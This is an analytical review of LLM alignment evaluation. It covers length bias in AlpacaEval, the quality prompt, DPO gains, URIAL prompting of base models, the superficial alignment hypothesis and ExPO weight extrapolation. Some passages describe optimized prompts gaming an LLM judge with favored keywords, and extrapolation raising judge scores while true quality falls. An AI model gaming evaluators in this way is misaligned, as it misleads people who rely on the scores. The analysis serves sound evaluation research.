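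The team also measured the quality prompt's gain under AdapAlpaca and had people judge the same comparisons. The 25 raters were professionals and researchers in the tech industry. Five of them judged each pair of answers, shown in random order. The table gives GPT-4's win rates in percent.

| Prompt | Judge, usual baseline | People, usual baseline | Length-controlled | Judge, AdapAlpaca | People, AdapAlpaca |
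|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality prompt | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

People preferred the prompted answers almost as often as the judge did, so the 20-point gain isn't a quirk of GPT-4. On AdapAlpaca, which compares answers with references of similar length, the gain shrinks to 7.8 points for the judge, about 39% of the original, and 8.9 for people. The length-controlled rate shows no gain. Also asking for relevance and logic adds little, since a plain request for detail already scores 55.4% on AdapAlpaca.

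Even the 7.8 points are uncertain, because they assume that unprompted GPT-4 would score 50% against the new references. It may not, since GPT-4 wrote those references under a different instruction. The word ranges are also so wide that a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer count as equally long. This may partly explain why concise answers, averaging 112 words, score only 28.4% against references that average 146. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used a much tighter match, within 200 characters, to compare two versions of a system that looks up documents before answering. On computer science questions, a win rate of 57.4% fell to 50.0% among the matched pairs. On materials science questions, it fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%, so matching does not remove every advantage.

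Hu and colleagues take the gap between the length-controlled rate and the human votes, which is 17 points for the quality prompt, as evidence of "inherent problems" with the regression. This comparison is unfair because those votes were between answers of unequal length. With length-matched human votes, the gaps are 5.6 points for the concise prompt, 1.9 for the detailed prompt and 9.5 for the quality prompt. The gap for the quality prompt is still large, and for that prompt I wouldn't trust the regression over direct comparisons.

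AdapAlpaca's win rates are remarkably close to the human win rates, never differing by more than 1.2 points across three models and three prompts. If the judge and the raters disagreed on even a fifth of the pairs, chance alone would usually produce a few larger gaps, so this result is worth replicating.

### The gain from preference training

Length-matched references can also test gains from training. Hu and colleagues compared the Tülu 2 models, an open family in three sizes, before and after DPO. Training lengthened the answers by about 80 words on average, to between 267 and 283.

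| Tülu 2 size | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca, before and after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 |

Between 68% and 84% of DPO's gain remains on AdapAlpaca. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but all three gains shrank. These percentages somewhat overstate how much of the gain remains, because the models start from higher rates on AdapAlpaca. In log-odds, the remaining shares are 53%, 56% and 67%, compared with 37% for the quality prompt on GPT-4. By this measure, length explains less of DPO's gain than of the prompt's, though the two tests used very different models.

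The three-sentence quality prompt raised AlpacaEval scores about as much as a round of preference training did. Measured in log-odds, the gains from the prompt were 0.85 to 0.91 across the four models tested with it, and the gains from DPO were 0.85 to 0.98 across the Tülu 2 models.

Gains from preference training also may not hold under a different metric or benchmark. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) found that most of its training methods raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled win rate. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, to score published Llama 3 8B checkpoints that had gained on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. All the preference-trained checkpoints scored below the SFT checkpoint.

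### Prompts found by automatic search

Hu and colleagues wrote their prompt by hand, but in *P3*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to search for better prompts. For each practice question, the model proposes several hints on how to answer, a second model answers with each hint, and a judge marks the answers. The first model is then given the marks and writes new hints. Questions that still get poor marks go into a pool, which the method uses to improve the system prompt, the fixed text that precedes every conversation.

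The resulting system prompt asks for "a comprehensive, step-by-step response" that is clear, creative and engaging. It resembles the handwritten prompt, but this isn't an independent discovery, because the search started from a prompt that already asked for a comprehensive, step-by-step solution. The full method fine-tunes a small model to write hints for new questions. A variant that skips this training and instead shows the answering model hints from similar practice questions does about as well on AlpacaEval.

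Averaged over five models, the full method raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 34.0% to 57.2% and the length-controlled rate from 39.6% to 49.7%, so the length-controlled gain was 44% of the raw gain. Zhang and colleagues list a length-controlled rate of 34.4% for Llama 3 70B without an added prompt, and Hu and colleagues' handwritten prompt brought that model to 42.6%. Roughly 8 of the model's 22 points of raw gain therefore remain after controlling for length, while none of GPT-4's gain does.

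On Arena-Hard, the average rose much less, from 51.9% to 57.1%. One of the team's ablations suggests that the system prompt contributed little to this gain. They added the prompt to PAS, an earlier method that also writes hints. The average AlpacaEval win rate rose from 47.5% to 54.2%, but the Arena-Hard average fell from 56.1% to 52.2%, and four of the five models scored lower. If the prompt made answers better in general, it should not have made them worse on harder questions. The optimized hints may have produced the Arena-Hard gain.

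The same method also improved results on tests with answer keys. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 84.8%, up from 72.9% with a simple request to reason step by step. This shows that prompts can bring out real ability, but the team optimized separate prompts for mathematics, so it doesn't show that the general-purpose prompt does the same.

### Is the fuller answer better?

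The human votes are the main evidence for a real improvement. People who saw both answers chose the one written under the quality prompt two thirds of the time, and they still preferred it when the answers were similar in length. Hu and colleagues' own theory also supports this, since it includes information as part of quality. They acknowledge that a thorough answer can serve the reader well, and object only to length that adds nothing useful.

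However, the raters were comparing answers without having to use them. A reader who needs one fact has to get through every extra paragraph, while a rater who reads both answers anyway has less reason to mind the length. In one of the paper's examples, the question is simply whether a tweet is offensive, and the tested model wrote more than 575 words about context and nuance. GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter reference, but the human vote went to the reference. Longer answers also make more claims that could be wrong, and the study did not check the added material for errors.

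I think part of the gain is real, in that people like the answers more, but most of it comes from length. Asking for 600 to 800 words reproduced the entire gain.

The prompt can change a model's place on the leaderboard. With it, Llama 3 70B scores 56.5% and passes unprompted GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 passes unprompted Qwen1.5 72B. If all four models get the prompt, their order doesn't change, because it raises their log-odds on AlpacaEval by nearly the same amount. The ranking is therefore usable if every developer uses the same prompt, but close to meaningless as a comparison of models if each can choose their own.

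Benchmarks that don't measure preferences are also sensitive to prompts. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts changed the order of models on five of seven benchmarks, and *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimizing each model's prompt changed which model came first on GSM8K. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it on chess puzzles. Giving every model the same prompt would not have been enough to preserve this order, because some models benefit more than others. But these gains at least reflect something the models can do, since a puzzle's solution is correct regardless of the prompt that led to it.

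A judged score offers no such assurance without a second measurement. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system for finding defects in which an automatic change to the prompt raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but left the system's precision unchanged. As *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains, the optimizer had found which keywords the judge weighted heavily and put them in every explanation. Only the separate count of correctly identified defects showed that the explanations sounded better without being better. The quality prompt is more benign, since people liked its results too.

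## Three examples in front of an untuned model

The prompts in the last section went to models that already behaved like assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents a prompt for base models, which have had only pretraining. Instead of answering a question, a base model may repeat it, add more questions or give background information. The paper's method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), shows the model a short transcript of an assistant answering questions, adds the user's question and lets the model continue.

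The transcript is the same for every question and has 671 words. It opens with instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, and to give well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. Three questions with answers follow. The first asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, declines the request and suggests talking to someone. Another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the other asks what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers to these two open with a greeting, go through numbered points and end by offering further help. Lin and colleagues wrote them this way because ChatGPT and GPT-4 often did the same.

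### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 training examples. Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

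First, the tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far, and ranks the possible next tokens. The researchers then check where the tuned model's token falls in that ranking. For Llama-2 7B and its tuned version, Llama-2-chat, the tuned model's token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%, averaged over 1,000 questions. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

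The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the two models' predictions matched on the name "Chihuahua" and on most of the facts about its size. The models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less and less after that.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always continues text that the tuned model wrote, so its mistakes never accumulate. The preceding text also nearly determines many tokens. After "Joe Sh" in an answer about Superman's creators, for example, almost any model will produce "uster". The count also weights every token equally, even though a single digit can decide whether an answer is right. Still, the comparison shows that a base model can keep writing like an assistant once it has a few words in that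 style, and URIAL supplies those words in advance.

### Scores against tuned models

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions, 42% of them from AlpacaEval. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. With URIAL, Llama-2 7B's average rose from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of its tuned version. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions, Mistral 7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2 70B by 4.74 to 4.67. GPT-4 itself scored 4.80.

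On the 70B model, the base version with URIAL averaged 171 words per answer and the tuned version 258, so length doesn't explain URIAL's win. The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama-2 7B averaged 3.18 with plainly written examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved for their similarity to the question, both well below URIAL's 4.33. Some of URIAL's advantage comes from its refusal example, but with the safety scores excluded it still averages 4.34, compared with 3.42 for the plain examples.

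The marking scheme may have favored URIAL. URIAL's instructions derive from Llama-2-chat's system prompt but add requests for structure, detail and an engaging tone, which closely match the clarity, depth and engagement that GPT-4 marked. People saw less of a difference than GPT-4 did. On 100 questions, they called the two Mistral answers equal 71% of the time, preferred URIAL's 20% of the time and preferred the tuned model's 9%. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 75%, 17% and 8%. If each question counts once, URIAL's leads are about 2.1 and 1.6 standard errors.

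In one published example, the tuned Mistral model was asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name and wrongly answered no, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name and the date. The base model evidently had the knowledge, and the prompt let it answer correctly. In another example, the tuned Llama-2 70B refused to suggest an original twist for a murder mystery, so URIAL deserved to win that comparison. But five of URIAL's ten suggestions were the same sentence with the last words changed: the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave this list full marks on all five qualities and praised its variety.

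### The gap on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models and on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the instructions Lin and colleagues used. The table gives the scores for the first and second turns.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
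|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

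URIAL leads only on the first turn with Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models on which it had won before, and by less than a quarter of a point. Those wins were probably due in part to weak tuning. Between Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B, the tuned version's first-turn score rose by 1.6 points, while URIAL's rose by 0.1. Zhao and colleagues also point out that Lin and colleagues chose their examples before the newer models existed, so the examples may suit the older models better.

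The second-turn gap exists partly because the examples in the prompt contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of 7.73.

Decoding settings also affect scores. URIAL's code always takes the most probable token and penalizes repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. But the settings don't explain the gains that Lin and colleagues reported, because they ran their base models without examples under nearly the same settings. The settings alone also fell well short of URIAL on AlpacaEval, where Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 2.9% without examples and 8.2% with URIAL.

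### More examples and random examples

To test whether a longer transcript would close the gap, Zhao and colleagues added random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to cover varied combinations of skills. First-turn scores rose until the transcript had about 20 examples and then levelled off, and on Llama-3.1 8B they fell slightly beyond 100. Second-turn scores fell as the number of single-turn examples grew. On AlpacaEval, Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 14.9% with ten SkillMix examples and 13.8% with fifty.

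Three random SkillMix examples, used in place of URIAL's, did as well as URIAL on MT-Bench with Mistral 7B v0.2 and better with Llama-3.1 8B. They scored clearly higher on AlpacaEval, with 12.5% against 8.2% for Mistral and 11.6% against 7.3% for Llama. So Lin and colleagues' three examples are not special, but quality does matter, since random triplets from an older dataset, Evol-Instruct, did worse than URIAL. SkillMix's AlpacaEval scores may be slightly inflated, because a later version of the model that judges AlpacaEval wrote SkillMix's answers.

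Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 candidates for an additional example on MT-Bench itself and kept the best one. It raised Llama-3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 7.3% to 8.6%. For Mistral, the first-turn score rose from 7.00 to 7.52, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 8.2% to 7.5%. Some of the MT-Bench gain therefore probably came from picking an example that happened to suit those 80 questions.

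They scrambled URIAL's three examples to find out what the model takes from them. These are the first-turn scores for the different versions.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers swapped between questions | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
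| Answers to questions of another kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone work almost as well as the full examples, so the examples help mostly by showing what an answer looks like, rather than how it follows from its question. Mismatched pairs do harm, presumably because they show an assistant that ignores the question. The questions matter more with six examples, where Llama-3.1 8B scores 7.81 with complete examples and 6.98 with answers only. Removing URIAL's written instructions made no significant difference. This weakens the suspicion that the instructions raised scores by naming the qualities the judge rewards, but doesn't rule it out, because MT-Bench gives one overall score, with no separate scores for depth or engagement.

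Fine-tuning on the same examples had a different effect from prompting with them. For Mistral, the two methods gave nearly equal first-turn scores with up to 50 SkillMix examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama-3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. But fine-tuning also improved second-turn scores, even though none of the examples had a second turn, so the fine-tuned models had learned something more general than the examples' format.

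### Later base models

In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) ran Lin and colleagues' test on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B's average score, excluding safety, was 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 after tuning, while EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, averaged 4.27 and 4.29. Llama's largest gap was in depth, where it scored 3.16 with URIAL and 4.51 after tuning. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that preference training explains Llama's larger overall gap, because its tuned version had it and EuroLLM's did not. If they are right, three examples can substitute for supervised fine-tuning but not for what preference training adds to a judged score.

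Small models gained less from URIAL. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning. Of its URIAL answers, 13.4% either never ended or contained unrequested code. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted these failures separately because a judge may still give such an answer a decent score.

*RIDE* (2025), which chooses and restyles its examples more systematically, again found that a base model outscored its tuned version on three datasets. The model was Mistral 7B v0.1, one of the two on which URIAL had already beaten the tuned version. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) gave base models four solved examples from the task being tested, but they scored below the best training method on every metric for every model.

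### What a new output layer can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. At each step, a language model's layers turn the text so far into a vector *h*, and a final matrix *W* turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. The researchers left all the base model's layers alone and added a correction Δ*W* to the final matrix:

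scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) *h*.

They trained Δ*W* on the tuned model's outputs, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the two models' next-token predictions. The corrected model can reweight its choice of words, but it processes the text exactly as the base model does. They count any improvement over the base model as superficial and the remaining gap with the tuned model as deeper knowledge.

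On Llama-2 7B and 13B together, the new output layer accounted for 58% of the gain from tuning in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It also accounted for the whole gain in avoiding toxic language and refusing harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and the percentage of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

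| Test | Model | Base | URIAL | New output layer | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-2 7B | 3.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-2 13B | 6.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.7 | 44.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 3B | 63.8 | – | 67.0 | 72.3 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-2 7B | 34 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-2 13B | 23 | 50 | 55 | 71 |
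| Truthfulness | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33 | 45 | 64 | 75 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen 3B | 40 | – | 65 | 74 |

The share for mathematics is smaller on the other two models, about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. Qwen has no URIAL results because the prompt usually made it end its answer immediately. The truthfulness figures come from answers to only 100 questions, classified for truth and informativeness by two fine-tuned language models, so a difference of a few points means little.

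In one of the mathematics problems, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it worked through the items in order and correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but then gave the total as $894. The tuned model reached the correct total of $694. Working in a more orderly way made most of the calculation right, so style can't be cleanly separated from ability in mathematics. The $894 total was wrong by a single digit, which would have been one small disagreement in the token count.

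### Ability or manner

URIAL's scores could be high because its three examples help the model use knowledge it already has, or because they supply an assistant's style that the judge favors. Most of the tests so far, including the human votes, don't separate these explanations, because a judge who likes the style will reward it in either case. The scrambled examples show that the prompt mainly conveys what an answer looks like, but a model could need that to use its knowledge.

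Chen and colleagues' mathematics results do separate the two, because the problems have known answers. On Lin and colleagues' test, excluding safety, Llama-2 7B scored 3.16 without examples, 4.34 with URIAL and 4.36 after tuning, so URIAL closed about 99% of the gap. In mathematics, URIAL closed 6% of the gap between the same two models, a gain of 1.2 points that could be due to chance, and it closed 5% for Mistral 7B. A judged score near the tuned model's is therefore poor evidence that the base model can do what the tuned one can.

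The result for Llama-2 13B is an exception. URIAL closed 43% of the gap in mathematics, far more than chance would explain. But Chen and colleagues took the last number in each response as the answer, and base models often kept writing after solving a problem, so part of this gain could come from stopping in the right place. Mathematics is also a demanding test for a prompt with no mathematics examples, and Lin and colleagues expected that mathematics and coding might still need tuning.

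With suitable examples, a short prompt can bring out more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity

C(*T*_δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ },

which is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target score with the model's help. The hypothesis then says that a pretrained model makes this length small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. Prompts, small training sets and stored weight changes all count as programs, so one can compare them directly.

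Without help, the pretrained models they tested solved at most 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of the best results at such short lengths came from prompts with a few worked problems. This is good evidence of elicitation, since half a kilobyte can't contain much mathematics. It supports the hypothesis better than URIAL's judged scores do.

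But their results also show where prompts stop helping. On IFEval, which checks by program whether a model obeys rules such as avoiding commas, the best scores required programs of more than a megabyte. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with about 6 gigabytes of changes, and its fully tuned version scored 82.8%. Critics had already objected that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data, which shouldn't happen if tuning only unlocks abilities the model already has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program may be enough for a good score but not for the best one. This answers the objection but weakens the hypothesis, which no longer implies that three examples can replace tuning.

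They also object to Chen and colleagues' measure, because they see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a change to the output layer can reach it. A prompt can affect every layer's processing without changing any weights. The 58% is therefore best read as what a change to the output layer can recover. In the experiments in *Represented but misread* (2026), the hypothesis held for how models represent a text but not for the models as a whole, because post-training had reduced the information available to some of them when they answered.

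URIAL's gain probably has two sources. It makes a base model answer the question and stop, which is a real improvement for users. It also supplies a greeting, a numbered list and a friendly close, which may raise the judge's score more than they should. Nobody has yet measured this second effect separately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives base models three examples in two versions, one with the original lists and emphasis and one with the same content but no formatting. Scoring the responses to both versions on a preference benchmark would show how much of the gain comes from the formatting alone.

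## Extrapolating a model's weights past its preference training

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ExPO, short for model extrapolation. Unlike a prompt, ExPO changes a model's weights, but only by arithmetic. It subtracts the weights of the SFT checkpoint from those of the preference-trained model to get the change that preference training made. It then adds a fraction of that change to the preference-trained model, which moves it further in the same direction.

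The idea came from the opposite operation, interpolation. Averaging the weights of an SFT checkpoint and its preference-trained version usually produced a model with a reward score between theirs. The preference-trained model may therefore itself be an average of the SFT checkpoint and a better model that nobody has trained. If so, one can solve for the better model's weights. The 2025 version of the paper, published as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, presents the method mainly as a way to shorten training.

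### The formula and the first-order argument

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The formula is

θ_new = θ_trained + α · Δ, with Δ = θ_trained − θ_SFT.

The number α sets how far to extrapolate. At α = 0 the trained model is unchanged, and at α = 0.5 the new model is 1.5 times as far from the SFT checkpoint as the trained model is.

Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Close to the trained weights, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

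Ω(θ_trained + αΔ) ≈ Ω(θ_trained) + α · ∇Ω(θ_trained) · Δ.

The gradient ∇Ω points in the direction in which Ω rises fastest. If its product with Δ is positive, Ω was still rising in the direction training moved the weights when training stopped, and a small further step in that direction improves the model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Preference training penalizes drift from the SFT checkpoint, so Δ is small and the approximation should hold. Training also probably stops before Ω reaches its maximum, because of that same penalty and because the reward signal is noisy. *EpiCoDe* (2025), which combines weight extrapolation with a special decoding rule, makes the same argument and also assumes that models are undertrained.

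But developers include the penalty because the reward they train on is an imperfect substitute for what people want, and the penalty limits how far the model can exploit the reward's errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model's result is further from the ideal when the reward has more error or the penalty is weaker. Extrapolation has roughly the effect of weakening the penalty after training.

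A toy model with two weights shows what can go wrong. The first weight, *u*, sets the quality of an answer's content, and the second, *v*, sets the answer's length. Preference training moves the model from (1.0, 1.0) to (1.2, 1.4), so Δ is (0.2, 0.4). With α = 0.5, the new weights are (1.2 + 0.1, 1.4 + 0.2), or (1.3, 1.6). Suppose the true quality is *u* − (*v* − 1.3)², so an answer can be too long. Suppose also that the judge's score is *u* + 0.5*v*, so longer answers always score higher.

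| α | Weights | True quality | First-order prediction | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | (1.3, 1.6) | 1.21 | 1.25 | 2.10 |
| 1 | (1.4, 1.8) | 1.15 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| 2 | (1.6, 2.2) | 0.79 | 1.43 | 2.70 |

The first-order argument is correct here for small steps, because quality is still rising at the trained weights. But quality peaks at α = 0.375 and falls back to its starting value at α = 0.75. The judge's score rises throughout, so an experimenter who saw only that score would pick the largest α available.

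### Twelve released models

Zheng, Wang and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models with between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters. They needed models whose developers had also released the SFT checkpoint, which ruled out the best-known families, such as Meta's own Llama chat models. For each model, they tried α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on held-out instructions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had compared. They kept the value with the highest average score from a reward model that wasn't used to train any of the twelve. They didn't use the benchmarks' own questions to choose α, which is better practice than in many papers of this kind.

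The table shows scores before and after extrapolation, with win rates in percent.

| Model | α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 0.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 7.82 → 7.91 |
| Starling 7B beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 8.10 → 8.18 |
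| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 7.63 → 7.69 |
| Llama 3 8B (iterative DPO) | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 7.72 → 7.80 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 8.13 → 8.26 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 0.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 6.35 → 6.38 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 0.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 7.00 → 7.26 |
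| Tülu 2 70B | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 7.79 → 8.03 |

On average, the raw win rate rose by 4.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.1, so 49% of the raw gain remained after controlling for length. All twelve models improved on all three measures. If each model's length-controlled rate were independently as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all twelve rising would be 1 in 4,096. The models shared their prompts and judge, so the true probability is higher, but luck is still a poor explanation for the pattern.

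The individual gains are much less certain. Four of the length-controlled gains (Zephyr beta, both Starlings and the smallest InternLM2) are smaller than the standard error of a single win rate on 805 prompts. If the two versions of a model are treated as independent, only Zephyr alpha, InternLM2 7B and Tülu 2 70B have gains larger than two standard errors. A paired comparison would probably put a few more models above that threshold.

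Most of the MT-Bench gains are tiny. Early versions of the paper reported a largest gain of 0.66, for InternLM2 7B. The newest version changes that model's score before extrapolation from 7.14 to 7.72, which reduces its gain to 0.08 and makes Llama 3 8B's gain of 0.37 the largest. The median gain is also 0.08. If individual marks have a standard deviation of about two points, the average of 160 marks has a standard error of 0.16, twice the median gain.

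InternLM2 20B had the largest raw gain, 10.1 points, but only 2.4 remained after length control. Tülu 2 70B had a smaller raw gain, 7.6 points, but 4.5 remained. Before extrapolation, InternLM2 20B's raw rate was already well above its length-controlled rate, which means it wrote more than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Tülu 2 70B wrote less than the baseline, so it had more room to add useful content. In log-odds, about 29% of InternLM2 20B's gain remained after length control, compared with about 51% of Tülu 2 70B's, so the contrast isn't an artifact of the percentage scale.

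Hu and colleagues measured the Tülu 2 models' raw win rates before and after DPO, which also allows a rough check of the first-order argument. If the log-odds of winning rose linearly, as the argument predicts, extrapolating with α = 0.5 would add half the gain from DPO. That would be a log-odds gain of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.43 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, and the actual gains were 0.34, 0.38 and 0.50. GPT-4's preference for these models therefore keeps growing at nearly the same rate past the end of training.

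However, the straight line describes the judge's verdicts, which were also linear in the toy model. Seven of the twelve models ended up with α = 0.5, the largest value in the search. In a wider search, the reward model's scores might have favored a still larger value. That would happen if the answers were still getting better, or if the reward model scored longer answers higher.

### A fifth of the training data

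The best-known ExPO result comes from a controlled experiment. Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained one SFT checkpoint, Zephyr 7B, with DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback's 61,000 comparisons and then extrapolated each resulting model. They searched a much wider range of α in this experiment. The SFT checkpoint had a raw win rate of 4.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of the data | α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
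|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

The model trained on 20% of the data and then extrapolated reached a length-controlled rate of 21.3%, against 17.3% for the fully trained one. That difference is about two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The shorter run took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 12, and the five-attempt search for α added about half an hour. Choosing α used 1,000 extra instructions, which could have given the extrapolated models an advantage. To check this, Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary models on those instructions as well, but the ordinary models still did much worse.

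It is fairer to compare the two models after extrapolating both. They then score 21.3% and 20.2%, too close to tell which is better. The experiment therefore supports the claim that extrapolation can replace most of a DPO run, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that less training followed by extrapolation makes a better model.

The values of α in the table are also far from the small steps that the Taylor expansion requires. With α = 8, the extrapolated model is nine times as far from the SFT checkpoint as the trained model is. Training on 10% of the data may have moved the weights so little that nine times the distance is still short, but this has to be checked in each case because the usable range of α varied widely. Extrapolation lowered the reward of the model trained on 20% of the data at α = 4, and that of the model trained on 40% at α = 0.6.

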